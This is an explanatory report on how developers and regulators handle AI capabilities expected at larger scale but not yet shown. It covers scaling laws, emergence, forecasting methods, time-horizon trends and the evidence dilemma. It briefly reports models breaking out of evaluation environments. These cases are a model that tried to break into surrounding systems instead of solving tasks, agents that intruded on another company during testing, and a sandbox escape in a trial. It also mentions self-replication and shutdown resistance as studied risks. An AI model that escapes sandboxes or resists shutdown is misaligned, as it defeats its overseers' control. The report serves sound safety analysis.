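# Governing AI Capabilities That Are Expected at Larger Scale but Not Yet Demonstrated

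## What does it mean for an AI capability to be projected but not demonstrated?

A projected capability is an ability that people expect a larger or later AI model to have but that nobody has yet observed. The expectation may rest on a measured trend, on theory or on expert judgement. Such abilities are a persistent problem for AI governance, the rules that companies and states set for building and using AI systems. Developers keep putting more resources into successive models, and newer models can usually do things that older ones could not. Companies and states therefore have to decide what protections to prepare, or whether to go ahead at all, before anyone has observed the ability.

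Often there is some evidence of a capability, but not enough to demonstrate it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached Critical, the highest level of cyber risk in the company's policy. A model at that level can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI had a few days of test results, which were strong but did not establish whether Astra had these abilities.

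### Basic terms

*Scale* means the resources that go into a model, chiefly *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Scale also includes data, model size and the compute the model uses when it runs. Training compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before the model exists, whereas the model's abilities can only be tested afterwards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models under the European Union's AI Act, depends on compute thresholds set in law. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's own policy on severe risks, instead bases its requirements on what a model can do. Both are mainly about *frontier models*, general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far.

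A *capability* is something a model can do, whether or not it normally does it. Testing for capabilities is difficult because a model may fail a task only for lack of the right instructions or tools. *Elicitation* is the effort to bring out the most a model can do through prompting, tools or further training. OpenAI tests for dangerous abilities using the strongest settings, its best supporting software, and a version of the model that almost never refuses. It still treats the result as a lower bound, since someone may later find a better elicitation method.

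A *capability threshold* is a stated level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. OpenAI's policy has two thresholds, High and Critical. High requires safeguards before release, and Critical requires them while the model is still in development. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found thresholds in nine. A *safeguard* is any measure that prevents an ability from causing harm. Examples include protecting the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft, training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its actions and limiting who may use it.

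*External deployment* makes a model available to people outside the company. *Internal deployment* is the developer's own use of it, before or without public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) separates internal deployment, in which employees use a model for practical work, from a research stage, in which they train and test it in sandboxes. Sandboxes are sealed computing environments that limit what the model can reach.

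### Four states of evidence

The worry about abilities that developers did not foresee is older than Astra. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) gave an early description of the "unexpected capabilities problem", in which dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and can also go undetected. They proposed regulating models that *could* have such capabilities as well as models that do, because many precautions have to begin before anyone knows whether a model has them. They judged that the models of 2023 did not appear to have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety, but named catastrophic offensive cyber skill as an ability that later models might have.

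"Unpredictably" and "undetected" describe different gaps in knowledge, though. One concerns a model that does not exist yet, the other a model that people have already built and tested. A division into four states keeps these apart. (The division is this report's own and comes from no company's policy or law.)

A capability is *demonstrated* when a model has shown it in a test or in use, under stated conditions. By 1 September OpenAI counted Astra's cyber skill as demonstrated. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes expert-led trials in which the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that broke out of the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer underneath. OpenAI's claim is about Astra "with the right tools and access", and those conditions are part of the finding. The Critical level refers to "many" hardened systems, but the expert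 trials that OpenAI described concerned one browser and one operating system, so someone still had to judge that the demonstration was enough to meet the threshold.

A capability is *not ruled out* when the model exists, testers have looked, and the results leave the question open. Astra was in this state in August. Taken literally, the phrase would fit nearly every model, because tests are much better at proving that an ability is present than that it is absent. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 1* illustrates this with lying. One lie in a hundred tests shows that a model can lie, but a clean record shows only that it did not lie in those hundred situations. Even if the tests were a random sample of everything the model will meet, a model that lies 3% of the time would pass all of them about one time in twenty (0.97 to the hundredth power is roughly 0.05),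 so a clean record does not exclude a rate of that size with much confidence. For dangerous abilities, the assumption of a random sample is too generous, because attackers look for the situations that testers missed.

In practice, companies do rule out capabilities. Under the OpenAI framework, when a model's scores stay below levels fixed beforehand, an internal group of senior staff may conclude that the model has not crossed a threshold or may ask for deeper study. To conclude this, the group must judge that the remaining doubt is small, which seems reasonable when scores fall far short of those levels. "Cannot rule out" becomes informative when scores do not fall far short, as with Astra.

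A capability is *forecast* when no model has demonstrated it but a measured trend suggests that a later one will. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) gives an example. It reports that the company's models went from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI expected the trend to continue and began planning as though each new model could reach the level it calls High. In February 2026 it deployed the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. This confirms the forecast only in part, because treating a model as High is weaker than showing that it is. The evidence for the forecast was also thin, since it came from two models three months apart. The score could not rise another 49 points, because it stops at 100. OpenAI was also projecting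 the skill behind the score, and the trend in scores does not establish how a given score translates into that skill.

A capability is *conjectured* when people can describe how a model might develop it but have no measured trend pointing to it. In 2025 OpenAI placed "autonomous replication and adaptation" in a class of capabilities for further research. The term covers a model that could cause severe harm by copying itself, resisting shutdown and acquiring the resources to keep itself running. OpenAI's reason was that its accounts of how the harm would happen were not yet mature enough for the closer tracking it gives cyber or biological capabilities. A capability can leave this class without any change in the models if someone devises a good way to measure it.

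Some projections fall between forecast and conjecture. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, tracks perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in material held back from its training. Lower is better. On OpenAI's own code, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT‑3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT‑4, and it is below 0.8 for the newest models. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70, but writes that he does not know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. A measured trend therefore underlies his projection that new capabilities will appear, but not any specific guess about what they will be.

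Even the first claim is limited in scope. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the figure reflects only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. GPT‑4 and GPT‑5.2, almost three years apart, had similar scores, and he attributes most of OpenAI's progress between them to later stages of training. The similar scores would therefore have been a poor reason to expect no new abilities.

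Forecast and conjectured capabilities are both projected. A capability that testers have not ruled out is in a different position, because the model is there and more testing may settle the matter. No amount of testing on today's model settles what the next one will do. Offensive cyber skill has passed through something like all four states in about three years: a possibility on a list in 2023, a forecast in December 2025, not ruled out in August 2026 and demonstrated in September. (The match is loose, since the forecast was about High and the later findings were about Critical.)

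### Hazardous and relied-upon capabilities

How to respond to a capability that has not been demonstrated depends on whether anybody needs it. A *hazardous capability* could cause severe harm if someone misuses it or if the model uses it without authorization. A *relied-upon capability* is an ability or safety property that a deployment needs to work or to be safe. The OpenAI framework lists several relied-upon capabilities that a developer might cite to argue that a model will not cause harm of its own accord, such as consistently following instructions even when they are vague, or applying human values in new situations.

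A lack of proof that an AI system has a capability does not make it safe to ignore the capability if it is hazardous, or to rely on it if it is needed. The more serious mistake is to assume that a hazardous capability is absent when it is present, or that a needed one is present when it is absent.

OpenAI's treatment of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, follows this logic. In one set of tests, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and a chance to break into surrounding systems instead of solving them. An earlier model, GPT‑5.6 Sol, tried to break in 56% of the time, and Astra never did. Yet in November OpenAI wrote that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" during the research stage, and that it relies heavily on sandboxes and other security there. The test result and the statement are consistent, because "never breaks in" is a claim of absence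 and has the same difficulty as the hundred tests for lying.

The two kinds of capability also call for different standards of success. Testers of a hazardous capability want to know the best a model can do, because one working attack in a hundred attempts is enough to demonstrate the capability. When a deployment relies on a property, testers want to know how badly the model can perform, because one failure in a hundred may disqualify it.

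The same skill can be both a hazard and something a developer relies on. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI expects models "to soon drive most security work", including defence against other models. OpenAI relies on this projected capability to the extent that its plans for future safeguards assume it. The capability also draws on much the same knowledge that makes Astra hazardous. A careful planner could be right to assume both that the skill is available to attackers and that it is not yet available to defenders.

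A developer can judge a model safe to deploy because it lacks a dangerous capability. OpenAI says that until 2025 it was confident its models were safe to release in the areas it tracks because of the models' limitations, and its framework still permits "lack of autonomous capability" as a safety claim. When a developer relies on inability in this way, the fact that a capability has not been demonstrated supports deployment only if the tests came close to ruling that capability out.

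### The timing problem

Waiting for a capability to be demonstrated is often inadequate because protections usually take longer to put in place than capabilities take to appear. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year when it upgraded to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. Pachocki writes that groundbreaking results then began to come out one after another. A developer's knowledge of its own models can change just as abruptly. OpenAI reached its August conclusion about Astra overnight, after a few days of evaluations.

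The engineering took longer. After its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cyber evaluation in July, OpenAI began rebuilding the environments in which it trains and tests models. OpenAI said on 18 August that this had already delayed work by several weeks, including a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for its latest models intended for deployment. Many workloads involving Astra had not yet moved to more secure systems, and the company's largest planned training run was on hold. Monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. OpenAI was extending existing safeguards, under a policy first published in 2023.

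The April 2025 version of that policy included a Critical level but did not specify the safeguards for it. OpenAI expected to update the policy before any model reached that level. Sixteen months later, OpenAI was still promising to revise the policy, eleven days after the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level.

Rules that bind several companies develop even more slowly. According to METR, the first company policy of this type appeared in September 2023. Sixteen companies promised in May 2024 to publish one, and four more joined them later. By December 2025 there were twelve policies, eight of which stated conditions for halting development. Anderljung and colleagues had called for government standards in 2023. At the end of 2025, the public rules that METR could compare with the company policies were a European code of practice and a California law, Senate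 Bill 53.

Compared with those intervals, OpenAI's December 2025 forecast gave about two months' notice of the first model it treated as High, and about eight months' notice of one that might be Critical. Work on a safeguard that takes a year to build would have had to begin while the capability was only projected. Some policies allow for this. Many are if-then commitments (if a model has a given capability, given safeguards must be in place), and OpenAI adds that it will start work on the safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. The most dangerous capabilities also require some safeguards before release, because the risks of developing and testing a model inside the company grow with its capability, as OpenAI acknowledged in August. Those safeguards have to be working when the model first gets access to tools.

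## How well can a capability be predicted before the model exists?

Developers can forecast fairly accurately how well a larger model will predict text, but they are much worse at forecasting what it will be able to do. Many forecasts of ability take two steps. The forecaster uses training compute to estimate how well the next model will predict text, then uses that estimate to forecast how well it will do on some task. Most of the difficulty is in the second step.

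### From compute to loss

During pretraining, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. The *loss* is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. *Perplexity* is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 7 is, on average, as uncertain as if seven tokens were equally likely. The log-perplexity that Pachocki tracks at OpenAI is therefore the loss, measured on the company's own code.

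Loss falls with training compute along a curve so regular that researchers call it a *scaling law*:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

Here C is training compute in FLOP and L(C) is the loss of a model trained with that much compute. E is the irreducible loss, which comes from the unpredictability of text and which no amount of compute removes. The rest, A·C^(−α), is the reducible loss. A sets its size, and the exponent α sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows.

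Suppose the scaling exponent α is 0.05. Ten times the compute then cuts the reducible loss by about 11%, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. If the irreducible loss E is 1.6 and the reducible loss is 0.4, the total loss falls from 2.0 to about 1.96, and perplexity from 7.4 to 7.1. Halving the reducible loss would take 2^20, or roughly a million, times the compute. The gains are small and require large increases in compute, but they are steady enough for a developer to plan around.

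Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, explain where the curve comes from. It follows from a formula with two inputs, the number of parameters N (the model's weights) and the number of training tokens D:

L(N, D) = E + a·N^(−β) + b·D^(−γ)

Training takes about 6·N·D operations, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model has to train on less text. The best split keeps the two reducible terms in a constant ratio, and the loss then falls as a power of compute, with α = βγ/(β + γ). If β and γ are both 0.1, α is 0.05, as in the example.

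The simpler formula therefore assumes that the developer divides the budget well, which developers did not do for a while. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that parameters should grow much faster than data, so companies trained several early models on too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the two should grow at the same rate. Later researchers traced the disagreement to choices of method, such as which parameters to count, that matter most in small models.

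Forecasters also have to gather most of their data from small models, because large ones cost too much to train repeatedly. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one of 268 million. The result depended mainly on how thoroughly they had searched for good hyperparameters, the settings (such as the learning rate) that a developer fixes before training. With 4 configurations at each size, no law was visible, and 16 were too few to estimate one. With 64, the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256. Good hyperparameters were easier to find for larger models. The share of configurations that came close to the best result rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. Anyone outside a company who wants to check its forecast needs to know how thoroughly the company searched for hyperparameters.

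The relationship has held across six orders of magnitude of model size, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report adds that the relationship is an empirical regularity and may break down beyond the observed range.

A small error in forecasting loss can mean a large error in forecasting the compute needed to reach it. Suppose the true exponent in the earlier example is 0.06 rather than 0.05. After a thousandfold increase in compute, the forecast loss is 1.88 and the actual loss is 1.86, an error of about 1%. But the model would have reached a loss of 1.88 with less than a third of that compute. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, as Bengio and colleagues report, so the forecast date for reaching that loss would be eight or nine months too late.

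### From loss to ability

Loss is an average over all the text in a sample, and most of that text has nothing to do with any given skill. To forecast a skill from loss, researchers have to work out what level of success corresponds to each level of loss.

Loss often predicts capabilities within one line of models, but mostly fails to across different lines. The 2026 paper by Lourie and colleagues relies on a finding that models trained on the same data and reaching the same loss have much the same abilities, even if they differ in size or design. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) ranked 18 reasoning models from six families by their loss on general web text and compared this with their ranking on six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. The rank correlation averaged 0.36, where 1 would be perfect agreement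 and 0 none. A company can therefore learn something from loss about its own next model, but loss is a poor way to compare models from different companies. This is a problem for shared thresholds based on perplexity, which is calculated from loss.

Even when the underlying skill improves smoothly, success on a task may appear suddenly. Consider a task with ten steps, all of which must go right. If the model succeeds at each step with probability 0.80, it completes the task 11% of the time (0.80^10). At 0.90 it completes 35%, and at 0.99 it completes 90%. At 0.50 the figure is 0.1%, which a test of a hundred tasks would usually record as zero. Someone who looks only at completed tasks will see nothing for a long while and then a steep climb, although success per step rose all along. (The sum assumes that the steps are equally hard and independent, and that the model cannot go back and repair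 a mistake. A model that can will do better than this.)

Forecasting each step and multiplying the results works only if the steps are known, can be tested separately, and improve smoothly. In published data, progress is often not smooth. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of how scores change with loss. Only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, scores fell as models got better at prediction, rose and then fell, jumped, showed no trend, or were too noisy to read.

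Details of the set-up could also change the result. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, improved predictably with scale in one group's experiments but not in another's, which used a different number of answer choices. The choice of text for measuring loss sometimes changed which of two training datasets looked better.

The 39% measures how often one family of curves fit well in fairly small models, not the chance that a forecast about a frontier model will come true. One of the trendless cases, a reading test called BoolQ, showed a trend once the models covered a wider range of loss. Lourie and colleagues limit the finding to current practice and think that better methods may overcome some of the difficulty. Still, the finding rules out assuming that a skill will scale predictably because loss does, so someone has to check this for each skill.

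### The dispute over "emergent abilities"

In 2022 Wei and colleagues defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, a definition quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025). In practice this meant that models scored no better than chance up to some scale and then well above it, as with multi-step reasoning. Wei and colleagues also wrote that many abilities improve smoothly with scale, that some get worse, and that on some tasks no model had yet beaten chance.

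Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that emergence might be a mirage. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they argued that the jump comes from how researchers score the answers. Exact match gives credit only for a completely correct answer, and scores on it jump. If researchers instead measure the probability that the models assign to the correct tokens, the same models improve smoothly, as they would on the ten-step task if each step were scored separately.

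The argument accounts for many jumps, but not all. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used a continuous, probability-based measure on CommonsenseQA and on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and still found emergence in both. They also point out that what people care about may itself be all-or-nothing. That seems right for hazardous capabilities in particular, because an attack that fails at its last step does not break into anything, even if the earlier steps have improved a lot.

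Some jumps in performance come from how people use the model. Bengio and colleagues give the example of adding large numbers, where models improved sharply once people prompted them to work step by step. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes a related explanation, in which abilities that look new may be by-products of two general improvements: larger models are better at learning from examples in the prompt, and further training makes them better at following instructions. It also notes that the improvement in learning from examples may be predictable.

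More recent work finds that whether a model has a capability depends partly on chance. Before training starts, a developer sets the model's parameters to random numbers, and different numbers lead to a different trained model. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao and colleagues trained many copies of models on addition and tested them on longer sums than they had seen in training. At many model sizes, the copies fell into two clusters, one good and one bad, with few in between. A researcher who trains only one model at each size may therefore get a bad one at one size and a good one at the next, which looks like a breakthrough, while other random numbers would have shown smooth improvement.

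In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the inner workings of Pythia, a public set of language models. They used five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, and ten copies of each that differed in their random start. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. All ten copies learned it at each of the two largest sizes, but some copies of the smaller models never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. In any one copy, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved version of the model and the next.

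The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. The researchers took the attention patterns from just after the jump and put them into the version of the model from just before it. Patterns from up to 16 heads recovered most of the missing performance. So the jump in these models reflects a real internal change, not only how the models were scored.

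These are tiny models and simple tasks, and nobody has shown that cyberattack skill in a frontier model arises in the same way. If it does, a forecast for a single training run can only be a probability. A company trains one flagship model at a given scale, so it cannot average over ten copies as the researchers did.

For planning, whether anyone had a smoother measure before a jump matters more than whether the jump was "real". Schaeffer's argument is a good reason to look for such a measure, but forecasters may not find one in time. Plots that smooth out a jump after it is known are weak evidence that forecasters could have found such a measure beforehand.

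### Predicting an ability from weaker models

Snell and colleagues studied the hard version of the problem, predicting at what point a later model will beat chance on a task when all existing models score at chance. Their method uses fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task. A fine-tuned model starts to beat chance earlier, at a higher loss, than a model that only sees a few examples in its prompt. The more fine-tuning examples it gets, the earlier this happens.

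Researchers fine-tuned saved versions of weak models on different amounts of data. For each amount, they found the loss at which the score starts to rise from its floor, then fitted a curve to how this point moves as the data shrinks. They extended the curve to the few examples in an ordinary prompt. On four benchmarks where the answer was already known, the predictions came within 0.1 of the true loss, and often much closer. In some cases they held for models trained with up to four times the compute, which is about ten months' notice if training compute grows fivefold a year.

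Ten months would be useful, but the conditions are demanding. The method needs a few hundred or more worked examples of the task, and for a dangerous skill that no model has, somebody would have to write them. An error of 0.1 in loss also ranges from minor to enormous depending on where a model sits on its curve. On the flat curve in the earlier example, it corresponds to more than 300 times the compute. (The small models in these tests were on a steeper part of the curve, where the same error costs less.)

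A benchmark score records only whether the model got the answer. Patel and colleagues get more information from each task by running an expert's written solution through the model and measuring how well it predicts each token. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still predict the crucial step well when given the steps before it. Measures based on these predictions improve smoothly during training, so a developer can extrapolate from an early stage of a run. Patel and colleagues forecast accuracy across an 18-fold increase in compute with about half the error of existing methods. On the ranking problem above, a combination of the measures reached a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss.

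The forecast applies within a training run, so a developer could get a warning after using only about a twentieth of the run's compute. That is late for building new safeguards but early enough to stop the run. The forecast also needs expert solutions, which can come from people or frontier models. However, the developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to use as the expert.

Another approach uses results from the whole field rather than from individual training runs. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses scores from about 7,000 models to estimate, for each amount of pretraining compute, the score that only the top 2% exceed. At 10^24 FLOP, this "capability boundary" was 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard competition mathematics.

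To test whether the boundaries last, they were fitted to models from one period and checked against models from the next few months. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models above the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the expected share. In mathematics, newer models kept exceeding the boundary, which means that the ability achievable with a given amount of compute kept rising.

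This result is reassuring about some skills, but Zhang and colleagues checked their boundaries only at amounts of compute that the earlier models had already covered. They tested whether the same amount of compute still produces the same score a few months later. Governance questions usually concern amounts of compute that nobody has used yet.

### Training compute is only part of scale

The mathematics result is probably due to how much developers now do to a model after pretraining. They fine-tune it, use reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning, and let it spend more compute on each answer. Zhang and colleagues found that models straight out of pretraining were already close to the boundary on knowledge benchmarks, but far below it on mathematics and instruction following. Pretraining compute is therefore a reasonable guide to what a model will know, but a much poorer one to how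 well it will reason.

The link between training compute and capability has weakened, as GPT‑5 and GPT‑4.5 show. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI probably trained GPT‑5 with less compute than GPT‑4.5, yet GPT‑5 does better on a range of benchmarks. A forecaster who knew both training budgets and ranked the models by compute would have put them in the wrong order. Rules that use a compute threshold have the same problem. Better algorithms weaken the link further. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of two to six each year. In a four-year projection, that range widens to between 16 and almost 1,300.

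*Inference compute*, the compute used when a model runs, further weakens the link between training compute and capability because it can change after the model is finished. A model that generates more intermediate reasoning before it answers gets substantially better results in mathematics and science. The same weights can therefore be more capable a year after release, when a user can afford longer runs or someone has built better software around the model. Forecasters have to state how much inference compute they assume, or it won't be clear whether a forecast has come true.

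A model also receives more queries as more people use it. Suppose it gives dangerous instructions once in 100,000 attempts. A test with 1,000 queries has about a 1% chance of seeing this even once, but over a million queries it is almost certain to happen. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate such risks from the small test.

A query that produces a refusal still has some probability p of producing the harmful answer, and researchers can estimate p even when it is very low. One forecasting method starts by estimating p for every query in the test. The score −log(−log p) of the most dangerous query rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. The method fits that line to the ten highest scores and extends it to the number of queries expected in deployment, to predict the score of the most dangerous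 query there.

Misuse forecasts for 90,000 queries, made from a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. In a broader set of tests on the single most dangerous query, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. A factor of ten is coarse, but it is much better than the zero that an ordinary test would give.

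The method assumes that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers did. Determined attackers adapt, so for them the forecast is more like a lower bound. The method also requires a model that already exists. It can help assess abilities and behaviours that testers have not ruled out in that model, but it cannot predict those of the next one.

### METR's time horizon

The most widely used trend in ability sidesteps loss and compute and plots performance against the calendar. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs each model on the same tasks, fits a curve of success against task length and reads off where it crosses 50%. A model with a horizon of one hour is one that succeeds about half the time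 on tasks that take a person an hour. (It may finish them much faster than that.)

The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, so its doubling time summarises the trend. The doubling time depends heavily on the start date the forecaster chooses, and also on the tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) replaced METR's older task set with a larger one in January, and the doubling times changed as follows, with the yearly growth factor calculated as 2^(365/doubling time in days).

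| Models released since | Doubling time, older tasks | Growth per year | Doubling time, newer tasks | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 7 months | 3.3× | about 196 days | 3.6× |
| 2023 | 165 days | 4.6× | 131 days | 6.9× |
| 2024 | 109 days | 10× | 89 days | 17× |

Two trends from the same table give very different projections for the newer tasks. For a model with a horizon of five hours, the trend since 2019 gives a horizon of 66 hours two years later, or less than two working weeks. The trend since 2024 gives nearly 1,500 hours, or about nine months of full-time work.

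Which window is the better guide depends on why growth sped up. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, sees two trends with a break in 2024 and suggests that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 may explain the break. If developers have found a method that keeps producing gains at the new rate, the short window is better. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027. Reinforcement learning started as a tiny share of training compute, so developers could scale it up very quickly, but they can't do that once it takes a sizeable share. On that view, the faster growth is partly a one-off. The data alone cannot show which explanation is right, and the short window rests on fewer models. METR's first hint of a speed-up in 2024 came from six data points.

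Fox argues that policymakers should watch the slope and not worry about whether a model's horizon is 12 hours or 16. The exact level does matter little, because at a doubling time of 89 days, the horizon grows from 12 to 16 hours in about five weeks. But the slope is very uncertain, because the estimate depends on the choice of window.

METR's estimates also changed when it switched to the new set of tasks. Those for two versions of GPT‑4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT‑5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. Lowering the early values and raising the later ones makes the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend. In March, it also made a correction to its method that lowered recent models' values by up to 20%.

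The measure is running out of long tasks. Most of the tasks used for the original figures took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treated readings above 16 hours as unreliable, and METR did not consider its June figure for GPT‑5.6 Sol robust. The page also warns that METR may measure some models late or not at all. Forecasters therefore have to extrapolate from the newest part of the trend, which is the least certain.

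The forecast also depends on the success rate required. Bengio and colleagues use the 80% horizon, which they put at about half an hour, with a doubling time of seven months. They project tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. Going from half an hour to eight hours takes four doublings, which is 28 months at their rate, or 12 months if the 80% horizon followed the fast trend since 2024. Bengio and colleagues also doubt that 80% is enough for many professional uses, and note that the test tasks leave out much of what makes real work messy, such as incomplete information. These reservations are serious for a capability that people rely on, but matter less for a hazardous one, since an attacker can often try again.

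### How past forecasts have turned out

Few forecasts have been checked against outcomes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted largely by language models and checked by researchers, lists this among the field's main weaknesses. Without such checks, nobody can tell whether events a forecaster calls "70% likely" happen about 70% of the time.

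Recent forecasts of specific skills have mostly been too low. A panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with good forecasting records, expected a score of 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming-contest problems, but the actual score was 33%. Bengio and colleagues report that experts in another of the institute's studies gave an even chance that models would reach 55% on undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. In September 2026, GPT‑6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of that benchmark, after Epoch AI, which maintains it, had corrected faulty problems. The experts were forecasting an easier tier, so models have very probably already passed the level they forecast for 2030.

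A forecast about virology went wrong in a more worrying way. In 2025 the institute asked experts when a model would match a strong team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory work. Most said after 2030. Later tests indicated that a model already on the market at the time could do it. The experts had misjudged what existing models could do, and better scaling laws would not have helped, because they lacked a test result.

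Trend lines have also underestimated progress. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how long a task models can do without writing out any reasoning. This matters for oversight because people can check written reasoning for signs of trouble. The same team's median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra, which appeared in September, is probably at 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because few of the test's tasks were too hard for Astra.

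ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions, shows that a score near zero is little help in forecasting. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported a best score of about 0.5% at its launch in March 2026 and 62.7% for Astra in September. Nobody could have fitted a useful trend to the first score. On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9% with a different software set-up that used features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context. Changing the set-up alone added 37 points, so even a forecaster who predicted the model perfectly could have missed the score by that much.

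There are errors the other way too. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027* in April 2025, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress. When it later graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, it found that measured progress had been slower. Broad milestones have also moved around a good deal. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, had at one time put general AI some 50 years away and by 2025 put it about five years away. In July 2026 the site's date was October 2032, roughly two years later than that implies. (None of these questions has resolved, so a later date is a change of mind and not yet an error.)

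AI researchers' forecasts have moved earlier in surveys, as Metaculus forecasts did up to 2025. Between two surveys a year apart, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The wording of the question alone could shift answers by 10 to 15 years. The same researchers gave a median date of 2116 for the full automation of labour, which requires companies to deploy the machines as well as build them.

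## Should rules act on a projection or wait for a demonstration?

A regulator who acts on a projected capability may impose needless burdens, but one who waits for a model to demonstrate it may act too late to prevent harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". They say that rules based on thin evidence may be ineffective or even harmful and may then become entrenched, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society vulnerable. The previous edition of their *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described early measures as possibly "ineffective or unnecessary" and warned that a sudden leap in capabilities could make late ones impossible.

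Slow lawmaking makes both mistakes more likely. Major legislation typically takes years, as Bengio and colleagues note. Even on the slowest of METR's trends, the length of task a model can complete grows roughly elevenfold in two years. If a legislature waits for a demonstration, models will probably be far more capable than the one that prompted the law by the time it passes. Legislators who start early have to write the law for models they have never seen.

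People also disagree about what they would be waiting for. In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have made developers of the most expensive models adopt and follow safety plans. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed it, arguing partly that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties or weapons resulting from advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, saying that the state's approach had to be based on empirical evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes both statements as typical of a wider movement for "evidence-based AI policy". The AI policy publication Transformer objected that nobody should want such evidence, because it would be a catastrophe. It also quoted Newsom as saying that the public could not wait for one.

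Newsom's two statements are compatible, because a model can demonstrate a capability without harming anyone. The experts saw Astra break out of a browser's sandbox in a controlled trial. Waiting for a demonstrated capability is therefore much less reckless than waiting for demonstrated harm, and arguments against one don't necessarily apply to the other. Waiting for a demonstrated capability is still risky, since the demonstration may come too late to build safeguards, or tests may miss the capability.

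### A worked example

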